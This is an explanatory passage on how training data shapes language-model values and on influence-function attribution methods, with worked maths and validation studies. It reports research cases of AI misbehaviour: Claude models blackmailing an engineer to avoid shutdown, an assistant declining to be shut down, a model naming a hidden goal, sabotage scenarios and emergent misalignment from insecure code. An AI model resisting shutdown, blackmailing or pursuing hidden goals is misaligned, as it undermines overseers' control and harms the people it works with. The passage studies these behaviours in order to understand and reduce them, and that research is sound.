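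Preference training on a standard dataset then changed little. On immigration, DPO raised support by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about values from comparing them. When they constructed pairs whose replies took clearly different positions, preference training did shift the model. Olmo 3's large change during DPO is compatible with this, since a much stronger model wrote the preferred reply in many of its pairs. The two studies also measured different things.

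Knowing what share of the post-training data each group contributed would not settle how much it influenced the answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups' majorities disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0 per cent, 10 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent, and scored the resulting models by

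agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

If Democratic answers make up 70 per cent of the data and the trained model sides with Democrats on 80 questions and Republicans on 20, its agreement with Democrats is 0.8, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.1. All five tested sequences of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning amplified the imbalance on reworded training questions. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models still moved towards the larger group, but less.

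Later training can also erase an earlier influence or leave it in place. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought models with leanings of every strength back to even agreement, while balanced DPO left them close to where they had started. Two models with the same final leaning could also differ in how easily that leaning changed. Under one intervention, a model that had leaned Republican in both training stages changed 2 per cent of its answers, compared with 10 per cent for a model that had been neutral after the first stage. Testing only the final answers would have missed this difference in training history.

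A model can acquire preferences even from text that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues used models with a known leaning to write training examples for smaller models. They left out all explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models still acquired the leaning. Other models wrote many of Olmo 3's SFT replies, so Olmo 3 could have acquired some of its values this way, and a search of the data for political content would not reveal them.

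### Predicting a change from the data

Attribution methods rank training documents by their effect on an answer, but some document will always rank first, even if it explains little. When the Olmo study traced the reply that validated psychosis, the top-scoring DPO pair favoured compliance over refusal, and the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal. The ranking could not explain why the pairs favouring compliance prevailed. The study therefore set the harder task of predicting, before any training on a dataset, how it will change a model's values.

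Its method represents both the training items and the values as directions in the same space. For a DPO pair, the direction is the difference between the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) for the preferred reply and for the rejected one. For an SFT example, it is the difference between the dataset's reply and the one the model would have given by itself. The direction of a value comes from the sample replies in the test. The prediction is then an average over all training items:

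predicted change in a value = average of (item's direction · value's direction)

The product is positive if an item pushes towards the value and negative if it pushes away. If three items score 2, 2 and −1 for "luxury", the average is 1, so the method predicts that luxury will gain relative to values with a lower average. The study repeated the procedure with gradients and with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text without using the model under study.

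Most of the predictions were better than chance. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for SFT. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier, shorter account of this work, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 (1 would be a perfect match) between the predicted and actual changes during Olmo's DPO stage. But most of the actual change was a decline in refusals, and they think the method was probably just detecting that decline.

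One dataset, meant to teach harmlessness, pairs a bad reply with a worse one. The method predicted that training on it would make Olmo safer, because the preferred reply was the safer of the two. But both replies were less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own, and training made it less safe. The model's starting point also mattered in another experiment. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs changed its values more than the original order did, even though the differences within the pairs were the same size. It was easier to make the model more cautious than to make it less cautious.

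The study calls its results "somewhat inconclusive". The method mostly predicted the direction of change correctly, but it doesn't estimate the size, and its predictions may reflect little more than a general shift in caution. One finding directly relevant to communities is that a random 1 per cent of a dataset gave much the same predictions as the whole. If the values are spread that evenly through the data, no small group of documents is likely to account for them.

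### The persona selection view

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why a little post-training can change so much. To predict the next post in a forum argument, a model has to represent what each participant wants and how they write. Pretraining therefore teaches it to continue text as many different characters, human and fictional. On this view, which builds on earlier work by others, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

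A strict version treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 0.1 to it being a saboteur. Careful programmers write a certain piece of insecure code 1 per cent of the time and saboteurs 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, after one such example the probability of a saboteur is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

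and the model should now behave like a saboteur in other matters too. Something similar happens in practice: models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people. The effect goes away if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then no evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, but they take these results as support for the general idea.

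They also point to behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. Claude has explained human sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors". When a researcher started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. This is about the closest the evidence comes to pointing to a recognisable body of writing, but too many sites now repeat the example for it to identify one community.

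In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles' activations differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant's, and the ordering of roles was nearly the same in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role's activations to the default assistant's. When Lu and colleagues shifted two base models' activations in this direction, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious callings. They conclude that the persona draws mainly on helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

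However, the axis came from the post-trained models. The experiment shows that this direction already means something similar in the base models, but it can't show that the direction would have stood out in an analysis of the base models alone. The consultant character also doesn't identify a source community, because clients, novelists and job advertisers all write about consultants, and Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an amalgam of many character types.

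Other findings fit the selection view less easily. Post-trained models contain some internal features that base models lack, often connected with refusal, although in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the total. In one experiment, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes, and the model has to continue the user's sentence. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the result that led to the task it likes 88 per cent of the time, while its base model was usually close to even. Dumas, in *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, mentions the interpretation that the persona steers the text even outside the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the model's predictions generally, or that the model may have acquired preferences of its own. They don't claim to know which is right, and they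 expect that much more reinforcement learning could teach a model goals that no pretraining character had.

The selected character can also change during a conversation. In simulated conversations, the models that Lu and colleagues studied stayed close to the default assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. A value measured in one reply to a practical question may therefore belong to a somewhat different persona from the one a distressed user meets after ten turns.

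### Documents written by the developer

Developers can also add new characters to the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario where the model faces shutdown. They suspected that where safety training had left gaps, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. As a partial check, they varied the AI's name in a related sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude.

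They then had language models write documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act, and stories in which AIs behave well. The stories were not about blackmail. Training a base model on a large collection of both, and then on ordinary chat examples, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmful requests, and behaviour improved further during that stage, so Olmo's stability in reinforcement learning does not hold for all models.

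Training data that explained the reasons for good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more than data that only showed it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the average misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the replies also explained the ethical considerations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues matched that result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a moral dilemma. Without the final step in preparing those conversations, in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

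These documents changed what the model did, though no outside community wrote any of them, so the developer belongs on any list of possible sources. The experiments cover only a few extreme scenarios and Anthropic's own models, and they are weaker evidence about everyday values. Even after this training, the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents describe. Outside communities also influenced the documents indirectly. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because it was trained on human text, and the same must be true of the models that wrote the stories.

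### Values that need two sources

A value may come from pretraining, as Olmo 3's political lean seems to, since it was already visible before post-training. It may come from post-training, like the neutrality that models picked up from GPT-3.5's replies. Or one stage may supply it and another bring it out. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this last possibility in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about different sets of rules, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. The fine-tuning data alone could not explain the difference.

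Removal experiments are easy to misread when two sources have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model argues for public childcare in 10 per cent of its answers if it trains on neither a parents' forum nor the developer's examples, in 15 per cent with either one alone, and in 70 per cent with both. Removing either source from the full mix lowers the rate by 55 points. Those two drops add up to 110 points, although the sources together raised the rate by only 60. With redundant sources, by contrast, removing either one seems to have no effect. To tell the two situations apart, an investigator needs all four models, including the one trained on neither source. Comparing Olmo's checkpoints before and after SFT can't do this, because the whole change would be attributed to SFT even if the examples only brought out what a forum had taught.

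## How influence functions score training documents

Separating the effects of two sources takes four trained models, and a web corpus holds text from thousands of communities. Influence functions need only one trained model. They estimate how its answer to a query would change if a single document had counted slightly more or less in training. The idea comes from statistics, where Frank Hampel published it in 1974. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and is the source of Anthropic's shutdown example.

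### The derivation

Suppose a model has parameters θ and trains on N documents. Write L(z, θ) for its loss on document z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N documents. Training searches for θ*, the parameters that make J as small as possible. To measure the influence of one document, say a forum post z, give its loss some extra weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the post, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing the post. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

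∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Now increase ε slightly from zero. The left side has to stay at zero, so its rate of change must be zero as well. The first term changes because the parameters move, and the second because ε grows, which gives

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Here dθ*/dε is the rate at which the fitted parameters move as the post gains weight. H is the Hessian of J, a table with one row and one column for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope of J along one parameter changes as another parameter increases, so the table describes how J curves. Solving for the movement gives

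dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the equivalent of dividing by it. The post pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and the curvature of J determines how far they go, much as the stiffness of a spring determines how far a given push compresses it.

The last step leads from the parameters to the query. Let f(θ) be a number that describes the behaviour under study, such as the loss on the assistant's answer that the state should pay for childcare. By the chain rule,

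influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products. Multiplying the influence by ε gives the predicted change in f. If f is a loss, a negative influence means extra weight on the post would make the answer more likely. Many researchers reverse the sign so the documents that most support an answer get the highest scores.

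Including the Hessian can change which document ranks first. Suppose a model has one parameter for everyday phrasing and one for how it discusses childcare. Nearly every document constrains the first, so its curvature is 10, while few constrain the second, so its curvature is 0.5. The query's gradient is (1, 1), post A's is (3, 0) and post B's is (0, 1). Leaving signs aside, multiplying the gradients alone gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature gives A a score of 3/10 = 0.3 and B a score of 1/0.5 = 2, so B ranks first. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the same effect in real models, where the correction favours influence on a specific concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

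### Ten numbers

A model with a single parameter is enough to check the formula by hand. Take ten numbers, five equal to 1 and five equal to 0, and choose θ to minimise the average of ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 0.5. Each number's gradient is θ − x, which is −0.5 for a 1, and the Hessian is 1. Removing a single 1 means setting ε to −1/10, so the formula predicts a change in θ of

−(1/1) × (−0.5) × (−1/10) = −0.05

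The mean of the remaining nine numbers is 4/9, so the true change is −0.056. The estimate is close, but it becomes less accurate as more 1s are removed.

| 1s removed | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.056 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.125 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.214 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.333 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

When all five 1s are removed, the scores add up to only half of the true effect. This is because the formula still divides by the original curvature, but removing half the numbers halves the curvature. The underestimate is larger if the query is the loss on a new 1, where the formula predicts a rise of 0.125 and the true rise is 0.375. The formula overestimates the effect of adding documents. It predicts that five extra 1s will raise the mean by 0.25, but they raise it by only 0.167.

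A single community rarely supplies half of a corpus, but the same error can occur when its share is much smaller. Suppose the corpus has a million documents and only these ten affect θ. Removing the five 1s still changes θ by −0.5. The predicted change is still −0.25, because the Hessian of the average loss and ε are both 100,000 times smaller. A small forum's summed score can therefore be much too low if the forum supplies a large part of the text on one subject.

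*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports the same tendency on real datasets, where the formula ranked groups of examples well but usually underestimated their effects. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) proposes adding the next term of the approximation to reduce this error. For the five 1s, that term would bring the estimate to −0.375, which is closer to the true effect but still underestimates it.

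### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that J is convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), that training has reached this point, and that the change in the data is small. Estimating a mean satisfies the first two assumptions, but training a neural network satisfies neither, because many different parameter settings can fit the data about equally well and developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. J may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the Hessian may not have an inverse.

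To get around this, researchers replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping also affects the ranking. In the earlier example, post A scores 0.27 and the other post 0.67 when λ = 1. When λ = 100, they score 0.027 and 0.010, so post A ranks first again. Very strong damping turns the method into a plain comparison of gradients.

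Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the resulting estimates with actual retraining and split the disagreement into five parts. The three largest arose because retraining starts from random parameters while the formula starts from the trained ones, because damping holds the parameters near their current values, and because training had not converged. The other two, the straight-line approximation and numerical error in the inversion, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. So most of the disagreement arises because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining.

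Influence functions estimate what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how a finished model's parameters would adjust if one document's weight changed, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the parameters away from their current values. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interpret their scores this way in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, as the response of a trained model's preferences to extra weight on a sentence.

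For a parents' forum, the score therefore estimates the effect of a small correction to the finished assistant. It doesn't directly estimate how the assistant would have turned out without the forum. Suppose debates on the forum helped the model learn early in training to represent two sides of a political argument, and the model then used that ability to learn from newspapers. A model trained without the forum might have learned less from the newspapers too, but a small adjustment at the end wouldn't reveal this. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such changes, including large reorganisations of what a model has learned.

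*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that influence functions also can't account for when the model saw a document, because the formula uses only the final parameters. The formula can't separate pretraining from fine-tuning either. It assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets together, which is wrong if fine-tuning has partly overwritten what the model learned from a forum.

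### EK-FAC

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. Older methods approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient iteratively, sometimes over thousands of steps that each took at least as much compute as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which simplifies the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

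EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent of one another. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that these two parts vary independently, so it can replace the layer's full curvature table with two small ones. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full table would have 2.56 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small tables have 32 million in total. The method then finds the directions along which the small tables act separately and measures the curvature in each direction again from data. Inverting then means dividing by the curvature plus λ in each direction.

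Approximating the Hessian takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once per model, and every query can reuse the result. Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian first also saves work, because each document then needs only its own gradient and one comparison. But a corpus has so many documents that computing their gradients takes most of the time. Grosse and colleagues used the same document gradients for dozens of queries, and for some searches they considered only passages that shared distinctive words with the query. Such a filter could discard a forum's posts if they make the same argument in different words.

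Their results are also limited because they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and used only the parameters of one type of layer. They computed the scores on a pretrained model, although the answer about shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant. Model size has since become less of an obstacle. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs, although each timed run scored only 512 passages.

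### TrackStar

To search a whole corpus repeatedly, researchers need to compute and store each document's gradient once. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data, about 160 billion tokens. Its method, TrackStar, first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few parameters with consistently large gradients don't dominate. It then uses a fixed random matrix to compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving which gradients point in similar directions. Finally, it applies a curvature correction computed from the compressed gradients and scales each result to length 1. The influence score is the dot product of the document's vector and the query's, so it lies between −1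 and 1.

At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would take up about 48 terabytes, compared with almost 6 million terabytes for the full ones. Building this store requires computing a gradient for every passage, but each later query requires only computing the query's own gradient and comparing it with the stored ones.

Scaling to length 1 stops long or unusual documents from appearing at the top of every list, but it also discards the size of each document's effect. A post that would barely change the model can score as high as one that would change it a lot. Adding up a forum's TrackStar scores therefore doesn't estimate how much the forum changed an answer.

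The curvature correction could make values harder to trace. Chang and colleagues found that the top passages often matched only the format of their test questions, so they made the correction play down whatever the queries had in common. This suits queries about thousands of unrelated facts. But if an investigator uses a hundred answers that all favour public childcare as queries, the correction could also play down the lean that the investigator wants to trace.

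### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the entire training run instead of using the Hessian. Each training step computes new parameters from the old ones and the documents in the current batch. The method starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters and carries it back through the training steps one at a time. At each step, it calculates how giving each document in the batch slightly more weight would have changed the query's loss. Adding up these effects for a document gives its exact influence on the query's loss in this particular run, even if the training loss is not convex or training has not converged.

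The order of the documents therefore matters. Suppose each document is a single number, θ starts at 0, and each training step moves θ halfway towards the document's number. If the model trains on a 1 and then a 0, θ goes to 0.5 and back to 0.25. The second step undoes half of the first, so the influence of the 1 on the final θ is 0.25. If the 0 comes first, θ stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5, so the influence of the 1 is 0.5.

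Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so MAGIC uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that stores some and recomputes the rest. In practice, each query costs three to five times as much as the training run. At that rate, one query about the full training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost between $8 million and $14 million. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) investigates how to recover the scores for many queries together.

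Long runs are also numerically difficult. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation overflowed on a full run of a model with only 86 million parameters, although it worked over stretches of 100 steps. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small extra weight on a document roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it often helps to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but the method then can't score documents the model saw before that point.

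For now, MAGIC suits fine-tuning better than pretraining. Even in fine-tuning, the scores depend on the order of the documents, so *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of Wikipedia advocacy, repeats the calculation with several random orders. SOURCE, a compromise that needs less computation, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, advise choosing the method closest to full differentiation that the available compute allows.

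MAGIC can still be inaccurate for large groups because it calculates the exact slope at the current training data, then extrapolates in a straight line. For the five 1s, it would also give −0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed a random 1 per cent of the data, but became less accurate as they removed more, up to 20 per cent.

### Bayesian and group influence

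Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by measuring how losses vary together. They make many small random changes to the trained parameters, favouring settings that still fit the training data, and record the document's loss and the query's value at each setting. The influence is

−covariance(loss on the document, f)

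If the losses on a post and an answer rise and fall together, more training on the post should make the answer more likely. In the ten-number example, the random settings of θ have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/10. The covariance between θ and the loss on a 1 is −0.05, so removing the 1 should lower θ by 0.05, which matches the first estimate. In networks, the loss can have a more complicated shape than the Hessian describes, and the covariance can reflect that shape too.

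This method needs no compute-heavy preparation, but it has to compute the loss on every document and query at every random setting. It is therefore efficient for small sets of text. In a test with 400 passages, 18 queries and 2,000 random settings, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. Doing the same for a pretraining corpus would mean running the model on all the text 2,000 times, which would take far more computation than training the model. Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens and about 3 billion parameters as the current limits. The scores also depend on how far the random settings are from the trained model, and there is no established way to choose that distance.

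Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, score whole domains at once in order to decide how much of each to include in pretraining. For a group of documents S, they use

influence of S on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ (sum of ∇L(z, θ*) over all z in S)

The total gradient comes from an ordinary pass over the domain's text, so nobody has to store or compare gradients for individual documents. If the domain is one forum, all its posts together get a single score.

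Wang and colleagues' formula for group influence gives exactly the sum of the individual scores, because multiplying a total by H⁻¹ is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. They argue that adding up individual scores misses how documents interact, but the same objection applies to their formula. Group influence takes less computation than adding up the scores, but it is no more accurate and would also predict −0.25 for the five 1s.

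### Choosing a query for a value

All the methods need a number f that represents the value being traced. The simplest choice is the probability of one specific answer. For the shutdown example, f was the probability of a reply in which the assistant declines to be shut down and says it enjoys living and learning. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. This result is easy to interpret, but a document can also score highly because it shares the answer's topic. If the assistant writes that free childcare helps nurses on night shifts, a high-scoring document may be about nurses.

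The order of phrases matters too. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A forum post that opens with "make it free" and then discusses the cost of childcare might get a low score on a query that begins with the cost.

One way to remove irrelevant content is to compare two answers that differ only in the relevant respect. Dai and colleagues did this to trace grammar, using pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. They couldn't use the model's accuracy as f, because a count of right and wrong choices stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. They used the margin instead, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and defined the loss on a pair as

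−log(1 / (1 + e^−margin))

They averaged this loss over several hundred pairs for each grammatical rule. For a value, the pairs could be matching answers for and against public childcare, so that most of the effect of talking about nurses would cancel out. But this loss gives more weight to weak preferences, with a pair weighted 0.5 at a margin of 0 and only 0.05 at a margin of 3. The plain margin would be better for tracing strong preferences.

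Another option is to average the gradients of many answers that express the same value. Suppose each gradient has a part of length 1 that comes from the shared value and a part of length 3 that comes from the topic and wording, which is unrelated across answers. Averaging 100 answers leaves the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the other part to about 0.3. Because the averaging happens before the search, even MAGIC needs only one calculation. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC with a query averaged over a set of biosecurity questions.

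Sometimes a value is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a target answer. Quirke and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and having a language model score how strongly each one expresses the value. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for support of public spending, subtracting their average of 0.5 gives weights of 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The query then measures how much each training document makes the first two answers more likely relative to the last two. Scoring errors affect the results, however. If the scoring model gives higher scores to confident answers, the search will partly find documents that taught the model being studied to sound confident.

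### Concept Influence

A query can also be a direction in the model's activations that stands for a trait, like the value directions in the Olmo study. In February 2026, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a study led by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, proposed tracing such a direction instead of an answer. If v is the direction and a(x) the activations at one layer while the model processes a text x, they set

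f = v · a(x)

and leave the rest of the influence formula unchanged. The search then looks for documents that would move the model's activations along v, whatever words the answer contains. It still needs some test texts, because the effect of a parameter change on the activations depends on what the model is processing.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code turned malicious in other matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. They scored every example for its influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones and trained the model again. A language model then rated the answers for evil from 0 to 100.

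Concept Influence predicted these changes better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The comparison is informative because the ordinary version's query was already broader than one sentence: it averaged the gradients of the model's five most evil answers. Kowal and colleagues report that training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 per cent, while training on only the examples ranked most influential produced a score of around 10 per cent.

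The choice of query can substantially change how training examples are ranked. In one case, a fine-tuned model asked about revenge recommended violence and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by theme. Ordinary influence functions gave higher ranks to examples about themes such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence gave higher ranks to those about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. On three of the four datasets, the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, even though they used the same model and the same approximation of the Hessian.

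Concept Influence is no faster than the ordinary method. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for the ordinary method, and neither figure includes preparing the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues report a twentyfold speed-up for a simpler method, Vector Filter, which took 57 seconds. It measures how far a training example's activations lie along v, without using gradients or the Hessian. Projection Difference, which took 142 seconds, makes the same measurement after subtracting the activations for the model's own reply to the same prompt. The Olmo study did much the same when it predicted the effects of SFT data.

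These shortcuts can work well. Kowal and colleagues used them to filter OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of its English text raised a model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When the model was trained on only the 5 per cent of examples that Vector Filter rated safest, it also reached 67 on the instruction test, and its evil score was 0.8. On the faulty maths data, however, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, because it measures how closely a document resembles a trait, and wrong sums don't look evil even when training on them makes a model behave worse.

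The approach is less certain to work for everyday values. Evil is a conspicuous trait, and the researchers knew which half of each dataset was bad. Everyday values may also overlap inside the model, as those in the Olmo study did. If the directions for "equality" and "child welfare" nearly coincide, a search for either will return mostly the same documents, and an investigator couldn't tell which of the two values the model had learned from a parents' forum.

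## Whether high influence scores find the right documents

An attribution method always produces a ranking. If posts from a parents' forum rank highest for an answer about childcare, the result looks convincing whether or not the forum influenced the answer. To test a ranking, researchers can retrain the model on different data, check whether the top documents are relevant to the answer, or compare rankings from different methods. Almost all of these tests use facts, grammar or maths, so researchers still largely have to infer how accurate the methods are on opinions.

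### Retraining, relevance and agreement

The linear datamodeling score is the standard measure of how well influence scores agree with the results of retraining. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, calculate it by training many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its documents to predict the model's loss on a test item. The score is the correlation between the subsets' ranking by predicted loss and their ranking by actual loss.

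The same calculation works for a value, such as support for public childcare. Suppose the influence scores predict that four retrained assistants will express this support in 60, 55, 50 and 45 per cent of their answers, and the true rates are 58, 49, 51 and 44 per cent. Only the middle two are in the wrong order, which gives a score of 0.8. Because only the order counts, a method that predicted changes a tenth of their true size could still score a perfect 1. The measure therefore can't detect the underestimates that influence functions produce for large groups of documents.

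The tail-patch check, which Chang and colleagues used for TrackStar, takes less compute. They gave the finished model one more training step on a top-ranked passage and measured how much more probable the answer became. This shows what the passage adds at the end of training, but not whether the model needed it to learn the answer.

Relevance is easier to measure if researchers can define which documents count as relevant. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten documents that are relevant. Mean reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first relevant document, averaged over queries, so a method that always ranked it third would score 0.33.

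A document can also match an answer's topic and style without supporting the answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and tested whether search methods could tell the true sources from decoys that kept the topic and style but lacked the necessary fact. The best of eleven standard methods placed a true source in the top ten for 37 per cent of answers on average. A ranking model trained on such decoys did so for 52 per cent. A forum post that discusses nursery fees in the assistant's tone but argues against subsidies would be a similar decoy.

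A relevant document may have no influence, such as a column that repeats an argument for free childcare the model has already learned. A list of nursery opening hours contains no argument, but it may influence an answer that uses the word "nursery" by making that word more probable. Agreement between methods doesn't prove which documents mattered, because two methods that simplify the calculation in the same way can make the same mistakes.

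### Models with known sources

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published a test in which they knew which sentences had taught the model a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained the property. If only the first model learned it, an accurate method should rank the removed sentences highly.

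The study trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three methods of scoring influence: GradSim, which multiplies gradients without correcting for curvature; TrackStar; and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the step that measures the curvature again. The grammar tests used sentence pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Removing the relevant sentences from the training data usually had a clear effect. For words like "anymore" that need a negation, the largest model chose the correct sentence in 86 per cent of pairs, while its counterpart trained on the filtered data did so in 54 per cent, close to guessing.

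Facts were much harder to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part. The filtered model lost 261 facts but still got about 400 right. It also gained some, because a model that hasn't learned about Warsaw can't confuse it with Prague. The attribution test used only the facts that disappeared.

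For each pair, the main ranking used a document's score for the correct sentence minus its score for the incorrect one. Precision at 10 reached 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars", 51 per cent for question word order and for words like "anymore", and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35 per cent in a general corpus and 26 per cent in Wikipedia. Even the lowest figure is far above chance, because the search covered about five million sentences.

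BM25, an ordinary search formula that ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight, beat the attribution methods on reflexives, which it found every time. It matched the best attribution method on question word order and did worse on everything else. Among the attribution methods, K-FAC was best on grammar, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. An investigator can't assume that the best method for one kind of query is best for another.

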